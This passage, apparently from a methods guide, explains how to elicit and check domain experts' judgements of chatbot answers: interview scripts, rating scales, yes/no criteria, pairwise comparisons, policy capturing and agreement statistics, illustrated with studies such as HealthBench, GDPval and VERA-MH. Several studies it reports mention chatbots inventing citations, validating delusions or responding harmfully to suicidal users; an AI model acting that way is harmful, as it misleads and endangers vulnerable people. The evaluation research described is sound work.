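2. "Now take me through the answer from the top. What did you notice as you read?"
3. "Please underline any passages that moved your score up or down." For each one: "What did this passage tell you?"
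4. "Was there anything you expected to see that isn't here?"
5. "Here is another answer to the same question. Which would you rather the tenant received, and what makes the difference?"
6. "Going back to the first answer, what is the smallest change that would raise your score by a point? What would lower it?"
7. "Now leave the answer as it is. Which facts about the tenant would make you score it differently?"
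8. "What might a newly qualified lawyer overlook here?"
9. "I'll tell you what I think I've understood. Please correct me."
10. "Here is a new case. Please score it first, as before."

"Not sure" is a useful option in the first question because an expert's uncertainty may reveal a gap in the task. Rastogi and colleagues offered it in their tool, and the practitioners used it for sentences whose correct label nobody had defined. If the lawyer is unsure whether to score the answer as legal advice or as general information, the researcher needs to know that before comparing her score with anyone else's.

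The comparison in question 5 reveals priorities that may not emerge when the lawyer discusses a single answer. Suppose the second answer asks where the tenant lives but has no draft letter, and the lawyer prefers it. This shows that she values the question more than the letter, even if she praised the letter a minute earlier. The second answer should differ from the first in only a few ways, or the interviewer won't know which difference mattered.

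Questions 6 and 7 are similar but produce different material. A change to the answer, such as adding a question about the move-in report, can become a rubric criterion, while a change to the tenant's situation, such as rent he still owes, shows when that criterion applies. Question 8 comes from practice with the Critical Decision Method, where interviewers use the comparison with a beginner to help experts notice what they take for granted.

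### Reasons that the question supplies

Suppose the interviewer asks instead, "Did it bother you that the chatbot never mentioned the move-in report?" Even if the lawyer hadn't thought of the report until then, she may say yes because it is a sensible thing for a housing lawyer to care about. The researcher then records a rationale that had nothing to do with her score. Even a plain "why?" makes her search for an explanation, and the experiments on verbal reports showed that this can change how people think.

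Answers to what-if questions are especially open to error. When the lawyer says she would have given the answer a 4 if it had included a question about the tenant's home, she is predicting her reaction to a text she has never read. Ericsson and Simon objected to hypothetical questions for this reason. Her prediction may well be right, but it needs checking.

*BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026), which introduces an interview method for collecting training data, describes two ways an expert can come to give an invented reason. An expert who feels challenged may defend himself with a coherent argument that played no part in his judgement. An expert may also invent reasons if the interviewer keeps asking after the real ones have run out. The method relies on the interviewer to sense when to stop, which does little to help a later reader of the transcript decide which reasons to believe.

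The simplest precaution is to get the verdict in writing before asking any questions. The interviewer's questions then cannot affect the original score, although they can still affect the reasons the expert gives. If the lawyer wants to change her 3 to a 2 halfway through the interview, the researcher should keep both scores, because she may have noticed a real fault on a second look or worked out from the questions what he hoped to hear.

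The wording of a question can also influence the lawyer's answer. "Is this paragraph too aggressive?" gives her a complaint to agree with, while "What did you make of this paragraph?" is neutral. The interviewer can start with open questions and get more specific later, as long as the transcript shows who first mentioned each topic. A researcher could then count the lawyer's remark about the report as her own if she made it in reply to question 2, and as prompted if she made it only after the interviewer brought it up.

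Zou and Xu advise interviewers to wait until the expert has finished a line of reasoning, then ask at most one what-if question about it, which should change something the expert has assumed without saying. Suppose the lawyer has just explained that the answer lost a point for giving the wrong deadline. Asking what she would think if the tenant had already sent his own letter might reveal an assumption, while asking whether the right deadline would have saved the point adds little.

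They also allow "decoy" questions, in which the interviewer deliberately states a wrong conclusion for the expert to correct. This seems risky. A confident lawyer will correct the mistake, but a polite or tired one may let it pass, and the transcript will then contain a view she doesn't hold.

The best way to check a stated reason is to test it on new scenarios. Suppose the lawyer says she took a point off an answer because it didn't ask about the move-in report. The researcher could prepare six pairs of answers to other deposit disputes, identical except that one answer in each pair asks about the report. A week later, the lawyer scores all twelve separately, in mixed order and among unrelated answers. If the answers that ask about the report score about a point higher, the result supports her explanation. If they score the same, she may have constructed the reason during the interview,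 or the report may matter only in disputes like the original one.

The researcher could also vary something the interviewed lawyer never mentioned, such as the tone of the letter, to see whether her account left out an influence on her scores. Another lawyer who hasn't read the interview could then try to predict those scores. If he does as well as someone who has read it, the researcher has learned from the interview only what any lawyer would have guessed. Nisbett and Wilson set this comparison as the standard for claims of insight.

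Question 10 in the script is a small version of this test. One new case can reveal an obvious contradiction, but a single score is too noisy to confirm a reason.

### What experts miss until somebody asks

A prompt can also reveal something the expert didn't look for but would agree is important. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied this with scientists who judged a language model's answers about their own papers. An author knows what her paper says, so she can recognise mistakes that would fool most readers.

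The team first built a list of possible faults. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their papers and commented on the model's answers. They and a model developer then labelled the faults, and a third scientist and a specialist in human-computer interaction helped them organise the labels into 20 types in seven categories. In the first round, the experts and the developer shared 20 of the 49 labels, while 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. One answer described how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using them. The developer noted that the answer lacked important detail, while the expert saw that it left out the main early test, from which the engineers had learned most of their lessons, and so misrepresented the sequence of tests.

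Ten other scientists and engineers, recruited at NASA's Langley Research Center, then took part in two-hour sessions. Each had written twelve questions about three of their own papers. During the session, they read the model's answers for the first time and commented freely, then worked through an inventory of 34 questions about specific faults. The researchers recorded and transcribed the sessions and coded the comments.

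In the first part, all ten said the model had misunderstood something in a paper, and eight said it had missed a main point. Some objections depended on knowledge an outsider would lack. For example, one engineer had asked about the benefits of a crash-safety system during "nominal operation" and complained that the answer didn't account for the fact that a crash is never nominal.

Almost nobody noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or page numbers. According to the published counts, one expert did so in the first part and eight did in the second, although the text names only five of the eight. The researchers suspect that the experts did not know models invent citations and had too little time to check them.

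The experts may have known how to check a reference but not done it. This omission differs from the nurses' unspoken cues because the prompt changed what the experts looked at as well as what they reported. The inventory is good for finding faults, but the comments in the first part are better evidence of how scientists normally read such answers. Similarly, a researcher who asks the housing lawyer about the deadline before she has scored the answer can no longer learn how she would have read it unprompted.

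The study had no control group. The same ten people looked at the answers twice, so some might have found more the second time without help. A fair test would have half of them reread the answers without the inventory. It seems unlikely that so many of them would have turned to the citations after a second reading alone, but the study cannot show how much of the increase came from the questions. The inventory also tired the experts. The model was fairly small and dated from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how often current chatbots invent references.

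The counts give a rough idea of what several interviews can find. Three interviews are almost certain to bring up a type of fault that eight experts in ten would mention unprompted, but the chance falls to 1 – 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, if only one in ten would mention it. These figures are only illustrative, because each scientist judged different answers and may have had no invented citations to find. But they suggest that adding interviews is an inefficient way to find something most experts overlook, and that one well-chosen question may work better.

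The ten new experts also raised all seven categories of fault without prompting and added three new kinds of invented content, including made-up equations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues take this as support for their list, but it is weaker support than it seems because the same team coded the new comments and used the existing labels where they fitted.

### Whether the questioner makes a difference

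Zou and Xu's method depends on who asks the questions. They pair a domain expert with a "knowledge engineer", and the two discuss one of the expert's decisions as equals, without a script. The engineer listens for steps the expert skips because they seem obvious, a habit psychologists call the expert blind spot. The engineer must know enough to follow the conversation but not so much that he skips the same steps. For the housing lawyer, a suitable engineer would probably be someone who knows what a deposit and a statute are but has never argued a deposit case.

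They put more effort into choosing the pair than into writing questions, because they doubt that a script can capture a good interviewer's skill. This is a reasonable worry about the ten questions above. However, a script makes the interview easier for another researcher to repeat, and without one it is hard to tell whether two experts differed or the interviewer asked them different things.

Zou and Xu tested the protocol on themselves, with Zou as the engineer and Xu as the expert. Their subject was storytelling in detective fiction and similar genres, so the study did not involve judging AI outputs. Xu explained his judgements on a set of topics both in conversation and in writing on his own, which produced 20 texts of each kind. The conversations took about three hours. Three language models then scored all 40 texts from 1 to 5 on five qualities without being told which were which.

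| Quality | Dialogue | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Making hidden assumptions explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Use of counterfactuals | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Information for the length | 3.02 | 4.07 |

The large difference in naturalness is weaker evidence than it appears, because the instructions defined naturalness by hesitation, trial and error and self-correction, which people leave in when they speak and delete when they write. Zou and Xu also deliberately kept these signs when they edited the transcripts. The written texts scored better on information relative to their length. The differences in completeness and counterfactuals were small enough to be due to chance. The two sets scored almost the same on hidden assumptions, which are what the engineer is supposed to bring out.

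The reported agreement between the judges is also odd. For naturalness, Zou and Xu give a Krippendorff's alpha of –0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They attribute this to the lack of variation within each set of texts. But if all three models gave one set nearly 5 and the other little more than 1, alpha across the 40 texts should be close to 1. Perhaps they calculated alpha within each set, or perhaps there is an error.

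Even without these problems, the experiment could not separate the effect of the questions from the effect of speech, because it compared talking to somebody with writing alone. Xu could have explained a third set of judgements aloud to a recorder, with nobody else present. If the conversations had still brought out more assumptions than the recordings, the difference would have been due to the questioner.

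Van Geenen and Witteman (2006), in *How experts reason*, came closer to a fair comparison by using both an interview and a think-aloud with the same experts. These were 16 underwriters, who decide whether to accept people for private health insurance, and four doctors who advised on difficult applications. In the interview, the researchers asked open questions, then closed ones to test their guesses about how each expert organised knowledge. They also discussed small problems from real applications, then summarised what they had understood and let the expert correct it, as in question 9 of the script. In the second study, the experts thought aloud while processing 30 old applications.

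The researchers looked for five ways of organising knowledge. One, which they call a frame, is a set of facts about a single thing, such as an applicant's age, weight and medication.

| Way of organising knowledge | Experts using it in the interview | Experts using it while thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 100% | 100% |
| Classifications, such as types of disease | 80% | 85% |
| If-then rules | 90% | 90% |
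| Sequences of steps towards a goal | 90% | 90% |
| Models of cause and effect | 85% | 80% |

With 20 participants, a difference of five percentage points is one person. Closed questions, such as whether the expert had an overall goal in mind, are easy to agree with, so it is reassuring that the same patterns appeared when the experts were simply doing their work. But the interview came first and may have taught them to talk in those terms. The comparison also covers only the form of their knowledge. An underwriter could use if-then rules in both studies but name different facts as decisive in each, and a researcher most wants to learn from the housing lawyer which facts are decisive.

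Van Geenen and Witteman started from a failed project. A Dutch insurer had commissioned a computer system to sort applicants into low, medium and high risk. The system needed doctors to estimate how likely each medical factor was to be present in each group, one factor at a time. The doctors found this uncomfortable and hard to understand, and the project collapsed. They could judge applicants, but the designers had asked for their knowledge in a form they did not use.

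## Surveys and rubric ratings

The Dutch insurer's project failed because its designers chose the form of the answers before they knew how the doctors thought. Every survey carries this risk, because the researcher decides in advance whether the housing lawyer will tick a number, answer yes or no, choose between two responses or write a sentence, and the lawyer can't report anything that doesn't fit. But a survey lets her judge dozens of answers in an afternoon, and any number of her colleagues can fill in the same form.

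### Rating scales

If the lawyer gives one answer a 3 on a rating scale and another a 2, the researcher knows which she thinks is better and roughly by how much, but not why. He also can't assume that her 3 means the same as a colleague's.

Researchers often try to recover some of the reasons by using a separate scale for each quality. Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, had ten psychiatrists compare ChatGPT's answers to 38 questions about an antidepressant with those of MIND, a model the researchers had built. The psychiatrists marked "disagree", "unsure" or "agree" for each answer's accuracy, completeness and safety, then picked the answer they preferred.

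The psychiatrists rated 70 per cent of MIND's answers as complete, against 56 per cent of ChatGPT's. They rated the two about equally safe and ChatGPT very slightly more accurate. Yet they preferred ChatGPT's answer in 58 per cent of the comparisons. They may have liked its brevity (45 words on average, against MIND's 84) or its plainer language. Researchers can use separate scales to explain an overall preference only if they have guessed which qualities matter, and here they had dropped a "clarity" scale to spare the psychiatrists work.

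Two experts can also choose the same point on a scale for opposite reasons. VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. One chatbot plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and an automated judge scores the conversation (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*). To validate the judge, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*) had clinicians rate conversations on the same scales. On the scale for supportiveness, a chatbot gets the worst rating, "high potential for harm", if it blames or belittles the user, but also if it validates the user so strongly that it might reinforce the danger. In 270 ratings on this scale, the clinicians recorded each of these faults once. A developer could not tell from the ratings alone whether to make the chatbot warmer or more reserved.

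The clinicians' form broke the scales down into 30 specific items, so a developer who keeps the items as well as the ratings can look up which fault led to the low score.

### Yes/no criteria

With yes/no criteria, the expert judges one listed property at a time, such as whether the response asks where the tenant lives. Her answers show which properties she found, and another person can check each one. They don't show how much a property matters to her or how well the response handled it, and they leave out any fault that isn't on the list.

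Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, took advice from clinical psychologists and psychiatrists and wrote seven yes/no questions about chatbot replies to people with psychosis. They chose this format partly because an earlier team had used a ten-point scale and found very little agreement between people and automated judges. Two raters applied the questions to 64 replies and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The new questions were also narrower than the earlier team's, so the improvement may not be due to the format.

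Validating a delusion is a fault on one question, and challenging one is a fault on another. A reply that agrees with a user that his neighbours are spying on him could therefore get the same total as one that tells him they aren't. As with VERA-MH, the separate answers resolve the ambiguity in the total.

High agreement on such questions doesn't show that they are the right questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a model reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." OpenAI, which also worked with clinicians, presents this as an improved reply, but under Reese and colleagues' criteria it has a fault because it challenges the delusion. Their two raters could agree perfectly about that reply while the profession remained divided over how to answer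 the man.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses yes/no criteria on a much larger scale. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries and that its conversations cover seven themes. The physicians wrote the criteria, most of which are specific to one conversation. GPT-4.1 checks a response against each criterion separately, and the score is based on the share of available points the response earns. The physicians therefore had to express their reasoning as criteria that a model could apply.

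OpenAI tested this automated grader against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data as 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each pairing of response and criterion. According to the paper, OpenAI reported agreement of 55 to 75 per cent, both between physicians and between physicians and the model. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of pairings, which implies agreement slightly above that range, so the two figures must come from different calculations.

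OpenAI's main measure for the grader was macro-F1. The F1 for "met" combines how often the grader is right when it marks "met" with the share of the physicians' "met" judgements it matches. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met", so a grader can't do well by marking everything as met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 rows of the data and got 0.707.

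However, these tests cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share, so they can't show whether a second physician would have accepted the thousands of criteria written for single conversations. HealthBench Professional, a successor from 2026, seems to address this. At least three physicians reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's summary, *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The benchmark has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that its score is adjusted for length because long responses can bias an automated grader.

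Researchers also have to decide how to combine the answers into a verdict. If they add up points, a chatbot can make up for a dangerous omission with several minor strengths. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to a response that meets too few of them. In VERA-MH, the most serious fault on a scale determines the rating, whatever else the chatbot did well. The housing lawyer probably has a view on which of these methods is closest to her own practice, but a form with only yes/no questions gives her nowhere to express it.

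### Choosing between two responses

In a pairwise comparison, the expert says which of two responses is better. She doesn't have to decide what a score of 3 means, so a strict lawyer and a lenient one can make the same choice.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, uses this format. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The team planned nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model, which would take roughly 2,000 hours of expert time if graders did them one by one.

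To measure agreement, the researchers scored a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, so it is 0.5 when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Average agreement was 71 per cent. Two graders who chose by coin toss and never declared a tie would average 50 per cent. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from the professional's. It would probably be lower for stronger models released since.

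A preference doesn't show how much better one response is or whether either is any good. Patwardhan and colleagues showed this by asking other experts to rate GPT-5's work in a sample of cases that the original graders had all recorded simply as losses. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 per cent "catastrophic", and in 23 per cent the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better after all.

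### Free-text rationales

A text box beside the score is the simplest way to collect reasons in a survey. GDPval's graders had to justify their choices in writing, and the researchers used software to sort the justifications by the reason a model had lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok's most common reason for losing was failure to follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The researchers then wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check the appearance of its files, a fix they would not have identified from the win rate alone. The prompt removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

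Each loss received only one label, and the researchers left the label blank if the reason was unclear. An expert who disliked both a wrong figure and an ugly slide would be recorded as having one complaint. Nobody can ask her a follow-up question. She writes the rationale after choosing, so it has the weaknesses of any retrospective report.

The wording of the comment box can help a little. Experts told to "Explain your score" may write an essay or almost nothing, whereas those asked "Which passage or omission affected your score most?" can name something specific that the researcher can check against the AI's response. Because experts tire of writing, it may also be better to request rationales for a random fifth of the scenarios than to collect a few words on all of them.

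### Blinding, order and pretesting

Experts may judge a chatbot by its maker's reputation, so researchers usually hide its name, but this is often not enough. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but admit that graders could have recognised the models by style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The team left the style alone because it was part of what the experts were judging. Researchers can at least test whether the blinding worked by asking the experts afterwards to guess which model wrote each response.

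Hish and colleagues hid the models' names but told the psychiatrists that all the answers came from AI. They included no answers by a clinician, and they acknowledge that this leaves room for a general bias against AI.

The order in which experts see responses can also affect their judgements. In pairwise comparisons, each response should come first for half of the experts, so that any preference for the first or second position cancels out. On a rating scale, a mediocre answer may look good after three terrible ones, and experts may become stricter or more tired over time, so each expert should see the scenarios in a different random order. In the VERA-MH validation, the clinicians rated conversations with one chatbot at a time. This matters little for measuring agreement between clinicians, but if another team used the same design to rank chatbots and its raters grew stricter, the last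 chatbot would look worse than it was.

The form should also ask for the overall score before the criteria, for the same reason that an interviewer asks for the expert's verdict before anything else.

Survey researchers use cognitive interviews to test the questions before the survey begins. An interviewer sits with an expert as she fills in the draft form and asks how she understands each question. The interviewer uses the think-aloud and the talk-through again, this time to study the form. If the draft asks, "Is the advice safe?", the interviewer could ask the lawyer to put the question in her own words, then ask what she would count as unsafe and why she ticked 3 instead of 4. She might say that "safe" means the tenant won't lose money, while a colleague takes it to mean that nobody could sue the chatbot's maker. They would then be answering different questions, which statistical analysis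 can't correct afterwards.

Three rounds of nine people are generally more useful than one round of 27, because the researcher can correct the form after each round and test the correction in the next. When experts are scarce, even two or three lawyers per round should catch the worst misunderstandings. Reese and colleagues did something similar when they tried their criteria on three spare prompts and rewrote the criteria that raters disagreed on. Disagreement shows which question is faulty, but an interview is more likely to reveal what people thought the question meant. An interview can also catch a question that everybody misreads in the same way, which disagreement can't reveal.

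### Agreement in the large studies

The figure of more than 170 experts often cited from OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations includes everyone who contributed over several months, including clinicians who wrote ideal replies or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users with signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. They judged that the new GPT-5 model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses than the older GPT-4o, depending on the category. They agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases.

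OpenAI does not report how many clinicians judged each response, whether they knew which model had written it, or what they disagreed about. The conversations were deliberately difficult, which may have lowered agreement. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes further advice from clinicians but gives no figure for their agreement.

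The VERA-MH validation is smaller and much better documented. After training, six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five scales, with three clinicians independently rating each conversation. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. All six worked for Spring Health, a mental-health company that helped develop the benchmark. Spring Health has since advertised that its own AI scored 82 out of 100 and beat general-purpose chatbots. Colleagues who trained together may well agree more than strangers would, so a replication with outside clinicians would be valuable. The clinicians found the simulated users' communication only "somewhat realistic".

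When two of these clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale (63 of 229 disagreements). The scoring rule is probably part of the reason. One serious fault is enough for the worst rating, so two clinicians who agree on every item but one can give opposite ratings.

| Study | What the experts decided | Experts and material | Reported agreement |
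|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Criterion met or not met | 186 physicians, 60,896 judgements | 55–75% |
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better, or a tie | Professionals in 44 occupations, 220 tasks | 71% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Response desirable or undesirable | Psychiatrists and psychologists, over 1,800 responses | 71–77% |
| VERA-MH validation | One of four ratings on five scales | 6 clinicians, 90 conversations | Alpha of 0.77 |

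The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the studies, because they depend on how agreement was calculated and how hard the cases were. In the VERA-MH validation, all three clinicians gave the same rating 75 per cent of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed 83 per cent of the time. Correcting the same ratings for chance gives an alpha of 0.77. GDPval also gives half credit for near misses.

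### Policy capturing

A researcher can also infer an expert's reasons from her ratings, without asking her for them. Psychologists call this policy capturing. The researcher varies features of the responses, has the expert rate each response, and uses regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers her ratings. Goldberg's statistical models of 29 clinicians worked in much the same way, with patients' test scores as the features.

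Suppose the researcher suspects that the housing lawyer cares whether an answer cites a source for the law and whether it refers the tenant to someone who can help. He takes ten tenants' problems and writes four versions of an answer to each, one with both the source and the referral, one with only the source, one with only the referral and one with neither. He keeps the versions otherwise as similar as he can. The lawyer rates all 40 answers from 1 to 5 in mixed order, preferably over several days, so that she doesn't notice the pattern.

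Her mean ratings are 4.5 for answers with both features, 4.0 with the source only, 3.0 with the referral only and 2.5 with neither. Adding a source raises the mean from 3.0 to 4.5 when there is a referral and from 2.5 to 4.0 when there isn't, so it is worth 1.5 points either way. Adding a referral is worth 0.5 points, with or without a source. Her policy is therefore:

rating = 2.5 + 1.5 × source + 0.5 × referral

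where each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The researcher now knows that a source matters three times as much to her as a referral, at least in these answers. She never had to explain herself, so she had no occasion to invent a reason.

He writes the answers himself because features tend to occur together in real answers. If chatbots that cite sources also write longer answers, he can't tell from real answers whether the lawyer likes the sources or the length. Even in his own versions, citing a source adds a line of text, so he may need to pad the others to match.

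The method can't detect the importance of a feature that is the same in every answer. If every answer gives the correct deadline, the deadline will seem not to matter, although a wrong one might have lowered the rating by four points. The researcher should also fit a separate equation for each lawyer. If one adds a point for a referral and another subtracts a point because she thinks it's a way to avoid helping the tenant, the average weight is zero, and the referral will look irrelevant to both.

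If-then rules cause a more serious problem. Suppose a second lawyer gives an answer a good rating only if it has both a source and a referral. She reasons that a tenant can't use a statute without help, and that a referral doesn't excuse unsupported advice. The last column of the table shows the ratings that the best equation of the same form, with one weight per feature, predicts for her.

| Answer contains | First lawyer's mean | Second lawyer's mean | Prediction for the second lawyer |
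|---|---|---|---|
| Source and referral | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Source only | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Referral only | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Neither | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

For the second lawyer, the equation gives each feature a weight of 1.0. A developer who trusted it would expect adding sources alone to raise her rating by a point, but the lawyer would still give those answers 2.5. The predictions are only half a point off, so the equation may look accurate even though it misdescribes how she decides.

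The researcher can fix it by adding a term for the combination. That term is worth 2.0 points, and the separate weights then drop to zero. But he has to think of the combination first. Two features make only one pair, but ten make 45 pairs and 1,024 possible versions of each answer, far more than any lawyer will rate. Rules that combine three or more features, such as "a referral matters only if the deadline is close and the tenant has no lawyer", are even harder to find. The lawyer might state such a rule in one sentence of a talk-through, and the researcher could then write the few answers needed to test it.

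## How agreement between experts is measured and why experts disagree

Two housing lawyers who score the same answers can disagree because they follow different policies, or because one of them is tired, overlooks a sentence or misreads the form. Researchers usually begin by summarizing all of this disagreement in one statistic. They can choose from several, and the same scores can show good agreement on one and very poor agreement on another.

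### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which two experts give the same verdict. If two lawyers each pass or fail 100 chatbot answers and give the same verdict on 90 of them, their raw agreement is 90 per cent. Raw agreement can be high by chance, because two lawyers who pass nearly every answer would agree on most of them even if they hadn't read any.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

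κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each lawyer kept her totals of passes and fails but assigned them to answers at random. The table shows two ways the lawyers could agree on 90 out of 100 answers.

| Answers | Both pass | Only first lawyer passes | Only second lawyer passes | Both fail | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
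| Half good, half bad | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mostly good | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In the first row, each lawyer passes 50% of the answers. By chance they would both pass a quarter and both fail a quarter, so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the second row, each lawyer passes 90% of the answers, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

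The drop makes sense if the exercise is meant to catch bad advice. The lawyers disagree about ten answers in both rows, but in the second row at least one lawyer failed 15 answers, and both failed only five of those. That is poor agreement for this purpose, and the 90 per cent figure does not show it. If a researcher publishes the four counts, readers can work out either figure.

Borgohain and Mariathas report that the physicians who tested HealthBench's automated grader disagreed with each other on 22.5 per cent of cases and marked the criterion as met 77 per cent of the time. If we treat every case as having two graders, chance agreement is about 65 per cent, so raw agreement of 77.5 per cent gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

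### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Plain kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, usually by making the penalty grow with the square of the difference. Krippendorff's alpha also takes distance into account, and it works for any number of experts, even if some of them skipped some responses:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

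For numerical scores, D_o is the average squared difference between two scores for the same response. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, whichever responses they belong to. Alpha is 1 if the experts always give the same score, and 0 if two scores for the same response differ, on average, as much as two scores drawn at random.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, divides the variance of the scores by its source:

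ICC(2,1) = V_responses / (V_responses + V_experts + V_residual)

V_responses comes from real differences between the responses, and V_experts comes from some experts being stricter than others. V_residual is the rest, such as variation from one expert's dislike of one response, or from carelessness. The "2" means that the researcher treats the experts as a sample from a larger profession, and the "1" means that the figure describes a single expert's score, not an average of several.

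Suppose expert A gives two responses a 4 and a 5, and expert C gives them a 2 and a 3. Both rate the second response one point higher.

The two scores for each response differ by 2, so D_o is 2² = 4. The four scores form six pairs, with squared differences of 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 9, so D_e is their mean, 20 / 6 = 3.33. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 / 3.33 = −0.20.

For the ICC, the responses' average scores are 3 and 4, which have a variance of 0.5. The experts' average scores are 4.5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 2. The residual variance is 0 because C always scores exactly two points below A. The ICC is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2 + 0) = 0.20.

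So two experts who rank the responses identically get a very low ICC and an alpha that looks worse than chance. This can happen with many responses as well as with two. If the experts' scores differ only by a fixed gap, alpha is negative whenever that gap is more than twice the standard deviation of each expert's scores.

A second version of the ICC, for consistency, leaves V_experts out of the formula and equals 1 in this example. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, calculated both versions when they compared automated judges with clinicians. For empathy, GPT-4o's consistency with the clinicians was 0.835, but its absolute agreement was 0.288. It ranked the chatbots in much the same order as the clinicians did but gave them higher scores, with an average of 4.78 against 3.96. The comparison covered only nine chatbots, so the consistency figure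 is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.331 to 0.891.

Which version to use depends on the decision. The gap between A and C hardly matters if a developer only wants to know which chatbot is better, but it matters a great deal if the developer will release any response that scores at least 4, because A would release both and C neither.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers usually label ICC values using guidelines that the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti published in 1994 for evaluating psychological tests. Values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. The 0.67 threshold for alpha comes from Klaus Krippendorff, who advised researchers to look for at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80.

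These labels are conventions. Badawi and colleagues follow another guideline for the ICC, under which anything below 0.50 is poor and 0.75 is only good. An ICC of 0.45 would therefore be fair in one paper and poor in another. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, call the mapping from kappa values to such labels inherently arbitrary. They use the agreement experts reach on each question as the benchmark for everyone else.

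How much agreement is enough depends on the consequences of wrong scores, which no cut-off reflects. An alpha of 0.60 may be high enough for deciding which of two draft letters to show tenants next week, but far too low for evaluating a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Agreement among the three psychiatrists who rated chatbots' replies for Jafari and colleagues fell below all these cut-offs. The researchers had written 90 prompts from imaginary users, covering ten kinds of risk, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion. The prompts varied in severity and in how openly the user described the symptoms. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 prompts, giving 360 responses.

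After a 90-minute calibration session, each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. This produced 8,640 ratings. Each psychiatrist then gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | A's mean | B's mean | C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
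| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

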